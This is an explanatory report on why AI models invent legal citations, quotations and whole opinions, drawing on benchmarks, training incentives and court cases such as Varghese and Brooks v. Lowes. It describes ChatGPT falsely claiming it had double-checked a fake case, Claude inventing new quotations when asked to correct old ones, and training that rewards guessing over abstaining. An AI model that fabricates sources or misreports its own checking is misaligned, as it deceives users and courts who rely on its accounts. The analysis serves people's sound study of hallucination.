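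The researchers chose the ten benchmarks in this short mid-2025 survey for their influence, and none is about case citations. There are exceptions elsewhere. One of the two leaderboards belongs to a larger project that includes a test of social bias, where the correct answer to many questions is that nobody can tell. Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but a model could score perfectly on that measure by getting every answer wrong and claiming 0% confidence each time.

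The effect on rankings can be large. Suppose an assistant's training text covers 85 of the 100 citations in a test, and it answers those correctly and declines the rest. It scores 85 under binary grading. A second assistant remembers the same cases but guesses at the other 15, with a 20% chance of being right on each. On average, it scores 88 under binary grading and produces 12 false citations. With a threshold of 0.75, the first assistant still scores 85, while the second falls to 52.

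Publishing a ranking doesn't change a model's weights, so the argument must also explain how benchmark scores affect training. Developers may keep whichever version of a model scores best, or they may reward correct answers in the same all-or-nothing way during post-training. Either would favour guessing. But the paper supports its claim with a proof and a survey, not an experiment comparing copies of a model trained under binary grading and under penalties for wrong answers. It says only that optimizing for these benchmarks "may" encourage hallucination. The proof shows which strategy is best under a given scoring rule, but not how strongly real training pushes models towards it.

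Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because if a search finds no suitable case, binary grading still favours writing a citation from memory over reporting that the search failed.

### Human preferences

Training on people's preferences may favour guessing too. If a rater compares a reply that cites *Varghese* with one that says no case could be found, the first probably seems more useful unless she looks up the citation. If she picks it, training makes similar replies more probable. This is an inference from how the method works. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* contains no measurements of how raters judge legal citations, and the nearest thing to evidence in it is WildBench's rubric.

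The same paper also reports evidence that post-training doesn't have to make fabrication worse. Training on preferences, whether from humans or from another model, reduces some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Developers can also train a model directly to refuse to answer, as Meta did for Llama 3.

The two effects are compatible because they may concern different falsehoods. A rater can often recognize a popular myth without any research but can't tell whether a decision starts on page 1339 without opening the volume. Preference training therefore probably corrects popular myths better than false citations.

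Training on unfamiliar facts has also had mixed results. The paper describes an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on new information first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

### Requests that assume a case exists

When Schwartz told ChatGPT to "show me more cases", his wording implied that more existed. A reply with no cases would look like a failure to follow the instruction. Post-training rewards models for doing what users ask, so such a request adds to whatever tendency to guess the model already has.

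Telling a model to decline doesn't always work. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers asked models for legal arguments and told them to stop if the facts gave no basis for one. Most of the models produced arguments anyway. The paper also cites *AbstentionBench*, a comparison across twenty datasets, which found that additional reasoning training can make models worse at abstaining. Binary grading could explain this if the training rewarded only correct final answers.

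### Ignorance and the tendency to answer

A false citation from memory requires two things: the model lacks the right citation, and it gives one anyway. Let u be the share of requests for which the model lacks a correct citation, and w the share of those requests that it answers regardless. The share of requests that end in a false citation is then

u × w

If a model doesn't know the right citation for 50% of questions and answers 90% of those anyway, it guesses on 45% of all questions. Halving either rate would halve that figure. Better memory or retrieval lowers the first rate, while training or instructions to abstain lower the second. A plain error rate combines the two, so it can't show which is responsible.

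Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tried to measure both. They built questions from 1,000 recent American court opinions and used them to test 21 models that had no search tool. In one task, a lawyer describes a client's problem and asks for authorities, and the answer key lists the decisions the court cited. One question concerns a passenger in New Jersey whose car the police searched without a warrant, and its key has more than a dozen citations. A second task gives a few of the court's citations and asks for the others. Each task has 4,899 questions.

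The score combines precision (the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list) with recall (the share of the list that the model produced). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on both tasks, scoring 6.80 and 6.35 out of 100. Legal training made little difference. SaulLM-54B, which was trained on legal text, scored 3.77 and 4.06. Size helped a little, with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scoring 3.82 on the first task and the 8-billion-parameter version scoring 1.47.

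These scores come from a very different task than the Princeton experiment, where more than 90% of GPT-5.1's citations were to real cases with matching names, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A model drafting a brief can cite any suitable case it has memorized, whereas here it has to reproduce one court's selection. If a court cited 20 decisions and a model lists five of them, all correctly, its precision is 100%, its recall is 25%, and its score is 40. Chen and colleagues also limited answers to 400 tokens, which leaves room for perhaps 20 full citations and hardly any explanation.

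The matching rule is also strict. One answer key lists a Supreme Court decision as "135 S. Ct. 1609", its location in a commercial reporter. The official reporter prints the same decision at 575 U.S. 348, but a model that gave only that citation would get no credit. The low scores show that models can't reconstruct a court's citations from memory, but u for ordinary legal requests must be much lower than the scores suggest.

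### What counts as a misleading answer

To measure models' tendency to answer, Chen and colleagues calculated a "Misleading Answer Rate", the share of answers scoring 40 or less that named at least one specific case or citation. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89.24% for the other, GPT-5 mini.

"Misleading" is a harsh word for some of these answers, and the rate of misleading answers is not a rate of fabrication. The model that correctly listed five of the court's 20 decisions scored exactly 40, so its answer would count as misleading. An answer containing only real, relevant decisions that the court did not mention would also count.

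Reviewers looked at a sample of citations that were not on the courts' lists and sorted them into four classes: cases that don't exist or that nobody could verify, wrong citations to real cases, real cases that don't answer the question, and real cases that may be relevant. This is just the breakdown a reader needs, but the paper gives no counts for any of the classes. (It does give a pass rate of 90.5%, which refers to the reviewers' check of the benchmark's own questions.)

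The prompts told the models to act as legal research experts and list the relevant citations directly, so a model could abstain only by disobeying. Schwartz's requests were much the same, which makes the setting realistic. But the 94% rate under these instructions doesn't establish that models would answer as often if the prompt allowed them to abstain.

The rate also includes a third task, which is scored oddly. The model reads an anonymous account of a dispute and has to name the case it came from, although the question is worded as a request for precedents on similar issues. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, gives two points out of five for naming the wrong case, or 40 on the 100-point scale. Eighteen of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44, about what they would have got by naming a wrong case nearly every time. A model with only 1.5 billion weights scored 53, well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5,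 a result that is hard to take at face value.

### Telling a model not to guess

A second experiment comes closer to isolating w. Chen and colleagues asked three open-weight models the same 9,798 questions twice, once with the original prompt and once with an added instruction not to guess. Under that instruction, a model that wasn't certain of a citation was supposed to say it couldn't verify one and discuss the legal issue without inventing names or numbers.

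| Model | Misleading answers, original prompt | Misleading answers, told not to guess | Abstentions, told not to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 98.3% | 1.7% |

The weights and the questions stayed the same, so the instruction must have caused the change. Some of the answers under the original prompt therefore came from a tendency to answer that a one-sentence instruction could suppress. Most of the answers persisted despite the instruction, which had almost no effect on Mistral 7B.

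The three models gave almost no correct answers under either prompt, as expected. The experiment therefore can't show how many correct citations the instruction suppresses, which would be more useful to know because a lawyer loses those citations when a model is more cautious.

The grading is also a reason for caution, because a different model, Qwen3-32B, did it this time. It gave Qwen3-14B an average of about 0.1 out of 100, whereas GPT-4o-mini had given the same model 2.54 and 6.34 on the two tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore rely on the change within each model rather than the absolute scores.

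### When the right answer is missing

Demir tested newer models, in versions available in October 2026, on a task that requires no recall of volume or page numbers. He used CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 passages from American opinions. In each passage a court cites a case and briefly states its holding, but the statement is removed and the model has to pick it from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was correct. In 1,670 questions he made this option the right answer by replacing the true holding with a similar one from another case.

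| Model | Correct on the original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Picked "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

All six models strongly tended to pick a holding even when none was right. More capable models weren't reliably more cautious. Claude Haiku 5.5 was more accurate than Mistral Small on the original test but picked a holding more often when none was right. These are mostly small, inexpensive models, and Demir ran those that can reason at their lowest reasoning setting, so the largest models might do better.

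Binary grading can't directly explain these results, because "none" earned full credit whenever it was correct. Earlier training may have made the models tend to choose a listed answer, as Demir suspects, or the models may have failed to detect that a similar-sounding holding didn't fit the passage.

A pilot with GPT-6 Luna points at least partly to the second explanation. Demir asked the model to state its confidence on 1,000 questions. When none of the holdings offered was right and it picked one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91%, so it wasn't guessing despite reporting doubt. Its stated confidence was still of some use, because treating every answer below 90% as an abstention reduced the wrong picks. However, a user would need questions with known answers to find a suitable threshold.

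### Whether the models recognized the cases

CaseHOLD comes from published opinions, which the models may have seen in training. Demir checked for this with 406 questions from the original test. Given the case's citation instead of the passage, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 34.7%, against 20% for random guessing. Some models have evidently learned to connect a citation with what the case decided.

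However, the models didn't need that knowledge to do well, because they could mostly work out the answer from the surrounding text. Replacing every case name and citation in the passage with an invented one lowered accuracy by between 0.5 and 5.7 points, depending on the model. Removing only the cited case's citation lowered it by about as much. All these checks used questions with a correct holding among the options, so they don't show whether recognizing a case makes a model less likely to choose "none". They also don't rule out that the passages were in the training text.

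A wrong pick in this test matches a real case with a real holding that doesn't belong to it. This error is closest to a misrepresented holding, not a fabricated citation. The test also supplies a list of options, which a lawyer asking a chatbot for authority doesn't do. It measures how often a model accepts a wrong answer it is given, so the 38–86% range doesn't estimate how often requests would produce an invented case.

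### Changing the balance by training

Demir also trained a model himself, which gives more direct evidence about the role of training. Before this training, the model, Qwen3-8B, chose "none" too often, unlike the six models above. It chose "none" for 58.1% of the questions that had a correct holding, and picked a holding for only 21.8% of those that had none. So not all assistants lean towards answering, though this one was too cautious to be of much use.

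Demir trained one copy of a model on the correct answers to 10,000 questions, including "none" where that was right. This copy wrongly chose "none" only 7.2% of the time, but it picked a holding in 38.1% of the questions without a correct one. He trained another copy to imitate Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The corresponding rates for that copy were 24.6% and 31.2%. The same starting model became more or less likely to give an answer depending on what it was trained on. Demir trained each copy only once and on a single task, but the result supports the view that developers can choose the balance between answering and abstaining.

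The best setting depends on how bad each kind of error is. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a second model, pplx-decider, agreed with it, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong holdings fell from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If the two errors are equally bad, the arrangement does not help, because total errors rise from 21.4 to 22.1 per 100 questions. If a wrong holding is five times as bad, the weighted total falls from 95.0 to 59.7. The penalty in a test with a confidence threshold likewise sets how heavily a wrong answer counts compared with no answer.

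### Eight ChatGPT models

In the Princeton comparison by Liu and colleagues, the rate of false citations fell from around 25% to 1.23% and then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The 92 prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found false citations. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001 compared with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o).

A stronger tendency to answer is one possible reason for the increase, but the newer models also wrote more citations per document. Writing more citations doesn't by itself raise the error rate per citation, but it could if a model uses the cases it remembers best first and then moves on to ones it remembers less well. Suppose the first five citations in a document each have a 1% chance of being false and the next five a 12% chance. A model that stops after five has an error rate of 1%, while one with the same memory that writes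 all ten has a rate of 6.5%.

The fame of the cases is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5.1's higher error rate. GPT-4o drew on the least-cited cases of any model in the experiment, yet it made far fewer errors than GPT-3.5. However, this comparison uses median citation counts, and GPT-5.1 might have made its errors on a group of very obscure cases that the median doesn't reflect.

The rate excludes abstentions, because a document in which the model declines to cite anything adds nothing to the number of false citations or to the total. The experiment therefore can't separate u from w, and the rise from 1.23% to 6.57% could reflect a change in what the models remember, how readily they answer, or how many citations they try to include.

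At GPT-5.1's rate, and if errors are independent, the probability that a brief with fifteen citations contains at least one false one is

1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹⁵ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. At GPT-4o's best rate it would be about 17%, and at 25% nearly 99%. Real errors probably cluster, because a model that knows little about a subject is likely to get several citations wrong in the same brief. Fewer briefs would then contain an error, but those that did would contain more of them. The average would still be about one false citation per brief.

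## Why models invent quotations and whole opinions

The false citation rates in the Princeton experiment, including GPT-4o's best of 1.23%, exclude false quotations, which are quoted words that do not appear in the decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says courts tend to recognize both plain errors, such as a fake case or a fake quote from a real one, and trickier ones, such as misstatements of the law from a real case.

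False quotations still appear in filings. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal prosecutor used AI to draft a brief that contained fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. In May 2026 a lawyer told a California judge that he had used Claude to write a motion with "phantom" quotations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026).

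### Remembering a rule and remembering its words

To quote a passage from memory, a model has to produce the right token at every step. If each right token has the same probability, the chance of reproducing the whole passage falls quickly with its length:

| Probability of each right token | 10 tokens | 30 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
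| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A reporter citation has only two or three tokens that are hard to predict, such as the volume and the page. A sentence of moderate length has about thirty tokens. Each word is usually easier to predict than a page number, but there are many more of them, and at many points a near-synonym would also fit. For example, a court may have written "must" where "shall" or "is required to" would have worked as well.

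A legal rule can be stated correctly in many wordings, but an exact quotation must use the court's wording. The probability that a model states the rule correctly is the sum of the probabilities of all the correct wordings. If there are a thousand of them, including the court's, and each has a probability of 1 in 2,000, the model states the rule correctly half the time but produces the court's exact sentence only about once in 2,000 attempts.

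Repetition helps models reproduce quotations, as it does with citations. But neither the older research on repeated text nor Niimi's 2026 figure of about 1,200 citations for academic references gives a threshold for sentences in court opinions. Those sentences also tend to be repeated less often than the case name. Suppose other documents cite a decision 1,000 times, one in ten of them quotes it, and the quotations are spread evenly over 20 passages. Apart from copies of the opinion itself, the training text then contains the case name at least 1,000 times, each of those passages only five times, and the remaining sentences perhaps not at all.

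These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a model can name a real case correctly and still invent what the court wrote. In a severe example, GPT-3.5 had a 100% error rate on quotations from appeals decisions in one part of Dahl and colleagues' experiment.

### What a quotation mark does

A lawyer who types a quotation mark normally has the source open and copies from it. For a language model, the mark is another token, and it only changes which tokens are likely to come next. It doesn't start a search or make the model copy from a source. After "the court held that" and an opening quotation mark, a formal sentence stating a legal rule is very likely.

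Pretraining gives a model a lot of practice at writing quotations without seeing their source. A brief in the training text may quote a dozen opinions, but the opinions themselves are usually in separate documents. The model still has to predict the quoted words, and it gets a lower penalty for a good guess in a judge's style than for no guess. A model can copy from an opinion in its input, but in a closed-book answer it has only its weights to draw on, and it uses the same quotation marks in both cases.

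### Real decisions with invented words

Judge Leibowitz of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida opened his order in *ByoPlanet International, LLC v. Johansson* (2025) with a statement that the integrity of court proceedings depends on everyone's candour and honesty. ChatGPT had produced the statement in response to the query "scalia quotes on candor" and attributed it to a concurring opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia in *Liteky v. United States*, 510 U.S. 540. Leibowitz called the statement "absolutely correct", but Scalia never wrote it, and his opinion in *Liteky* was the opinion of the Court, not a concurrence. ChatGPT had expressed a true rule in invented words, and the only errors were presenting them as a quotation and attributing them to Scalia.

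A brief in the same litigation contained a worse error. The lawyer, James Martin Paul, had admitted using ChatGPT for his filings without checking the citations. His brief quoted a real decision, *Hood v. Tompkins*, as saying that "Rule 11 sanctions require bad faith, not clerical error". (Rule 11 allows federal courts to punish lawyers for baseless filings.) *Hood* doesn't contain those words or discuss bad faith. Paul was answering a complaint about his own false citations at the time, and the invented quotation directly supported his argument.

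A model with access to the text of a real decision could replace a false quotation with a genuine one, or find that the decision contains nothing suitable. Neither better memory nor better search could correct a quotation from an invented decision, because there is no opinion to quote.

Another quotation in Paul's papers was almost right. He quoted *Sciarretta v. Lincoln National Life* as "The key to unlocking a court's inherent power is a finding of bad faith". The opinion has "that inherent power" instead of "a court's inherent power", and the sentence is one page after the one he cited. Leibowitz declined to conclude that AI had written the quotation. A model that had partly memorized the sentence, or mixed it with a similar one from another opinion, could make this error, but so could a person typing from memory.

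ChatGPT's text of *Varghese* also cited real cases for quotations they did not contain or points they did not support. Castel listed six such decisions, all cited by the correct name, volume and page. Several involve bankruptcy but do not discuss the automatic stay, the rule that halts lawsuits against a bankrupt debtor. *Kaiser Steel v. W. S. Ranch* involves a different kind of stay. The Supreme Court held that a federal court should have paused its case until a state court interpreted the state's constitution. ChatGPT may have connected these cases with the topic through words such as "bankruptcy" and "stay", while retaining little of what the courts decided.

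### The text of *Varghese*

Schwartz asked ChatGPT for the actual cases as well as summaries. Each time, it gave him what it called a "brief excerpt", with a caption, legal analysis and citations, according to his declaration, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*.

The excerpt of *Varghese* named three real judges as the panel. Adalberto Jordan and Robin Rosenbaum sit on the Eleventh Circuit, but Patrick Higginbotham is a judge of the Fifth. The docket number, 18-13694, has the right form for an appeal filed in 2018. As with the page number, the plausible guess matched a real one, which belongs to a different Eleventh Circuit case, *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*.

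Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". The opinion begins with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese. The plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, who could not board an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy (liquidation) as a tactical response to losing in the district court, but the opinion later refers to his Chapter 13 bankruptcy (a repayment plan). The airline is also bankrupt, in China. The opinion abruptly brings up arbitration, leaves many quotation marks unpaired, and stops without a conclusion.

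Most of these details are plausible on their own. Overbooking is a common complaint against airlines, Guangzhou is China Southern's home city, and Schwartz had asked about bankruptcy. But ChatGPT had no real dispute to draw on, and it contradicted facts it had already written. A newer model would probably keep the plaintiff's name consistent, which would make the fake harder to spot.

The other invented opinions have similar faults. *Petersen v. Iran Air* confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent. *Miller v. United Airlines* applies a treaty on international flights to the real 1991 crash of a domestic flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. It also mentions a United bankruptcy in December 1992, but there is no public record of this, though United did file for bankruptcy in 2002.

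*Varghese* is clear on the legal question, though. The passage Schwartz quoted in his brief describes the argument that bankruptcy tolls the time limit and continues "We agree." The software developer Simon Willison (2023) reprints this passage in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, along with another that cites *Zicherman* for the same rule. The real *Zicherman* concerned damages for a relative's death. ChatGPT had supported an invented opinion with an invented quotation from an Eleventh Circuit decision that does not exist as cited. Both the opinion and the quotation gave Schwartz the answer he had asked for.

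### How one invention leads to another

When Schwartz asked ChatGPT for the opinion, the conversation already contained the case name, the citation and a summary of the holding, and the model based its response on all of it. In legal text, an opinion normally follows a case name, docket number and list of judges, so an opinion was a likely continuation.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied this effect in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They built three sets of questions on which the models often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with at least one false claim. When the researchers tested the models on those mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%. The researchers call it snowballing when a model commits to an early mistake and then makes further mistakes that it would otherwise have avoided. The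 survey *Towards Reliable Medical Question Answering* (2024) describes the typical sequence, in which a model first answers yes or no and then writes an explanation to fit that answer.

Missing knowledge therefore can't fully explain these errors. However, the percentages depend partly on how readily each model rejects claims in general, since a model that rejected everything would identify 100% of its mistakes.

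Whether *Varghese* was a snowball in this sense depends on whether ChatGPT could have recognized the case as doubtful in a fresh conversation. Willison tried something close to this on 27 May 2023, when he gave ChatGPT 3.5 the citation and asked for a complete summary. Sometimes it wrote a realistic fake, and sometimes it replied with an apology that it couldn't find any information. He found it surprisingly difficult to get a full description without obvious warnings. Schwartz's earlier conversation may have made ChatGPT more likely to elaborate. But Schwartz did his research before March, and OpenAI may have changed the model before Willison's test.

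A model doesn't always stay consistent with its opening words. When Kazei made Qwen3-1.7B begin its replies like refusals, most of the replies went on to answer anyway, so the tendency to answer was stronger there than the tendency to stay consistent. Both tendencies would have favoured an answer in Schwartz's case, since he had asked for an opinion and ChatGPT had already described one.

ChatGPT's assurances about *Varghese* fit the same account. In the transcript reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Schwartz asks whether it is a real case, and ChatGPT's answer is yes. When he asks for its source, the answer includes an apology "for the confusion earlier" and a claim to have confirmed "upon double-checking" that the case is real. ChatGPT had already given that answer, and it had no means of double-checking anything. Willison guesses that the training text contains many conversations in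 which people who are asked if they are sure reply that they have checked. That would also explain why ChatGPT apologized before repeating its answer, when an apology usually comes before a correction.

An assistant with a search tool really can check a case. One without a search tool can still write that it has done so.

### Asking a model to correct its own quotations

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, decided on 18 May 2026, a lawyer named Wilkins used Claude to write a brief, according to the ruling reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026). A law clerk reviewed the draft and found invented quotations. Wilkins asked Claude to correct them, but it invented more, and he filed the new version without reading it. The Straits Times reports that Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. of the federal court in western Louisiana found seven quotations that were missing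 from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. Edwards fined Wilkins $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

The list of errors identified the wrong sentences but presumably didn't include what the courts had written. If a user rejects a model's guess of page 1339, nearly 1,400 other pages remain possible, and rejecting a false sentence leaves far more alternatives. The request to "correct" a quotation also implies that a correct one exists, much as "show me more cases" implied that there were more.

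Neither account reports which version of Claude Wilkins used or whether the model could search for the opinions. If it could, the failure involved more than memory. Even without a source, Claude could have deleted the quotations, paraphrased them or said that it couldn't verify them. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that telling a model to do this can help, though not with every model.

Using several models doesn't necessarily help either. A legal column on Mondaq (2026) describes a Connecticut lawyer who used Open Law, Claude and ChatGPT to draft one filing, which contained four false quotations and four misrepresented holdings. In another case that week, a litigant without a lawyer consulted four AI platforms and still filed several false quotations. The column doesn't explain whether either person used one tool to check another. If none of the tools has the court's opinion, though,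 their agreement is weak evidence that a quotation or holding is accurate.

Supplying the opinion makes the task much easier. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead*, gave seven models the full text of New York Court of Appeals decisions and asked whether 3,396 short claims about them were supported, refuted or not found in the text. The best models reached 97% accuracy but still accepted some unsupported claims. The models did worse when the opinion didn't address a point than when it contradicted the claim. Performance fell most on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent absent from the opinion.

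This benchmark tests descriptions of a decision, because Demir and Canbaz filtered out direct quotations when they chose their example claims. Direct quotations are simpler to check because, once someone has the opinion, a text search can show whether it contains the words. A person or a model still has to judge whether the words support the point.

### Why a confident tone is not evidence

Judges and lawyers mostly write in firm sentences, and a model trained on their work learns to do the same. It can write "We agree" as easily in an invented opinion as in a real one. Post-training may reinforce the habit if people who compare answers prefer the more confident one.

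Tone is useful evidence only if it differs between true and false answers. Let r be the share of cited cases that are real, a the probability that the model sounds confident about a real case, and b the same probability for an invented case. The chance that a confidently presented case is real is then

a × r ÷ [a × r + b × (1 − r)]

At the GPT-3.5 models' error rate in the Princeton experiment, r is about 0.75. If the model sounds confident about 99% of real cases and 97% of invented ones, the formula gives 0.754, so a confident tone raises the reader's estimate that a case is real from 75% to 75.4%.

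Those two percentages are invented, but some models come close to them. The Polish models almost never refused or hedged, even about athletes who do not exist, so a reader could learn practically nothing from their tone.

A model's numerical estimate of its confidence, or the agreement between its answers in several new conversations, can be more informative than its tone.

In 2023, every page of ChatGPT's website carried a notice that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The notice was true, but it was the same for *Tseng*, a real case, and *Varghese*, an invented one. Like a tone that never changes, it didn't help readers tell which case was real.

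## Whether fabrication is inherent in next-token prediction

People who call fabrication inherent in language models may mean at least four things, and an argument against one may not refute the others.

| Supposed source of fabrication | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of matching text | A model that gives citations their real frequencies must also give some probability to false ones | A well-fitted base model that writes no false citations |
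| Writing one token at a time | Errors accumulate, or a model starts a citation that it can't truthfully finish | A model that writes this way without fabricating |
| Limited memory and data | The weights can't hold every case, and the training text leaves some out | False citations to cases that the model has stored correctly |
| How developers train and deploy assistants | Developers reward answers over abstentions and often provide no search | Equally frequent fabrication after developers change both |

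Next-token prediction inherently involves matching text and writing in tokens. Limited memory and data affect any system that learns from examples. Developers could train and deploy assistants differently and still use next-token prediction.

### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that errors accumulate in any model that writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

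(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of being entirely correct. This calculation assumes that every token carries the same risk, that the risks are independent and that a model never recovers from a mistake. Citations don't fit the first assumption, because most of their risk lies in the volume and page numbers. If an answer has ten citations, each with two high-risk tokens that go wrong 1% of the time, all ten citations are right 82% of the time.

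The more general reply, which Kalai and Vempala also rely on, is that any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as next-token probabilities. The probability of a token after a given opening is the total probability of the documents that continue the opening with that token, divided by the total probability of all documents with that opening. If a collection contains only true citations, "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, 516" is always followed by "U.S." and "217". A model with exactly the collection's probabilities would never write "F.3d" there, so its e would be zero for a text of any length. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares writing in tokens to human speech, which also comes out one word at a time, and attributes the errors to fitting the distribution of text.

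This reply shows that the right probabilities exist, but a real model has to calculate them. When Schwartz asked for cases on tolling, ChatGPT would have had to work out whether a suitable case existed before it wrote the first letter of a name. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, which may not be enough for this, although intermediate reasoning lets it do more before it names a case.

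Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured how reasoning affects hallucination when models answer legal questions. Each conversation had three turns, and the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looked up the sources and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% without reasoning and 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting, even though it cited more distinct sources with reasoning (920 instead of 647). If errors accumulated with length, the rate should have risen. But Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting, so extra computation doesn't always help.

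Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the false references in the first turn appeared again later. The error rate on legal questions also rose in later turns, though this may be partly because those questions were harder. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that an early factual error tends to persist roughly unchanged, neither growing nor being corrected quickly. That would fit a model that repeats *Varghese* once the name is in the conversation, but it is a much weaker claim than LeCun's formula.

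### Models that fill in text out of order

Diffusion language models offer a more direct test, because they don't have to write from left to right. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, using the words on both sides of each blank. Such a model could fill in a page number before the case name.

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion models with similar models that write from left to right. LLaDA has about the same design and size as Llama 3. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, so those two should have much the same knowledge. The researchers mainly used base models, and asked them factual questions based on Wikipedia and, separately, questions about things that don't exist.

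| Model | Method | Wrong, among questions answered | Accepted nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Left to right | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 95.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 92.5% | 98.5% |

Both diffusion models did worse than their counterparts. Guo and Tan say this is partly because the models can't change a token once they have filled it in, even if later tokens make it implausible. An early error can still spoil the rest. More steps improved Dream's long answers but not those of LLaDA, which filled in its text mostly from left to right anyway.

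The comparison doesn't include case citations, and the models are small and immature. Many of the 200 bad outputs people examined broke down into meaningless fragments or changed the subject to mathematics or programming, which would deceive nobody. But models can evidently make things up without generating text from left to right.

The base version of Dream accepted nearly every question, but the fine-tuned version refused too many. In this case, post-training changed the tendency to answer far more than the switch to diffusion had.

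### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to the word "hallucination" because they say it suggests that a model is trying to perceive the world and failing. They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On their account, the correct citation of *Tseng* and the invented citation of *Varghese* both count as bullshit, because ChatGPT produced them in the same way.

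The premise about training is largely right for base models, since the next-token penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. But the conclusion that fabrication is inherent doesn't predict how often a model will be wrong. It applies equally to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, whose rates of false citations in the Princeton experiment differed by as much as twentyfold.

The internal features for familiar and unfamiliar names also complicate the argument, because they can make a refusal more or less likely. In a related test, Fan and colleagues used a set of 350 short questions to ask models about invented artworks and papers and real but obscure ones, with the same wording for both. The models abstained more often on the invented items. If their answers had no connection with what exists, they should have abstained equally often on both.

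The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves just enough trace in the training text to encourage a guess. Many court decisions are obscure in this way. A model may recognize such a case and still write the wrong page number, and "indifference" then fairly describes how little the model's uncertainty affects its answer. Post-training can strengthen the link between uncertainty and answer by rewarding true answers and justified abstentions. GPT-5.2 abstained much more with reasoning than without it, while the two DeepSeek models in the study showed the opposite pattern.

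### Range and validity

Another argument comes from a game in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan. An opponent secretly chooses one set from a known list of infinite sets of strings and reveals its members one at a time. The player must produce new members of the same set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some method produces only valid new strings after some finite time, even if the player never learns which set the opponent chose.

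Suppose the opponent reveals 4, 8 and 16. The set might contain all multiples of four or only the powers of two from four upwards. Writing 32 is valid in both cases, but writing 12 is valid only in the first. A cautious player never writes 12, and so misses part of the set if it contains all multiples of four.

Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas study this loss in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2025). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* summarizes this line of work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

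The trade-off matters less for citations than for most writing, because a lawyer needs a few real cases on the point, not a sample of everything courts have published. An assistant could therefore give up range and cite only cases that it has memorized well or has in its context, though it would lose some useful obscure decisions. Citations also have no equivalent of the safe guess of 32, because no rule extends known citations to new ones.

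Next-token prediction makes this policy hard to learn, though. Most sentences in a brief are new, so a model has to generalize to write them, but it has to stop generalizing when it reaches a page number, and training doesn't mark the difference. Even so, the models people use may be far from any mathematical limit. GPT-4o cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 and still made fewer errors.

### How much space citations need

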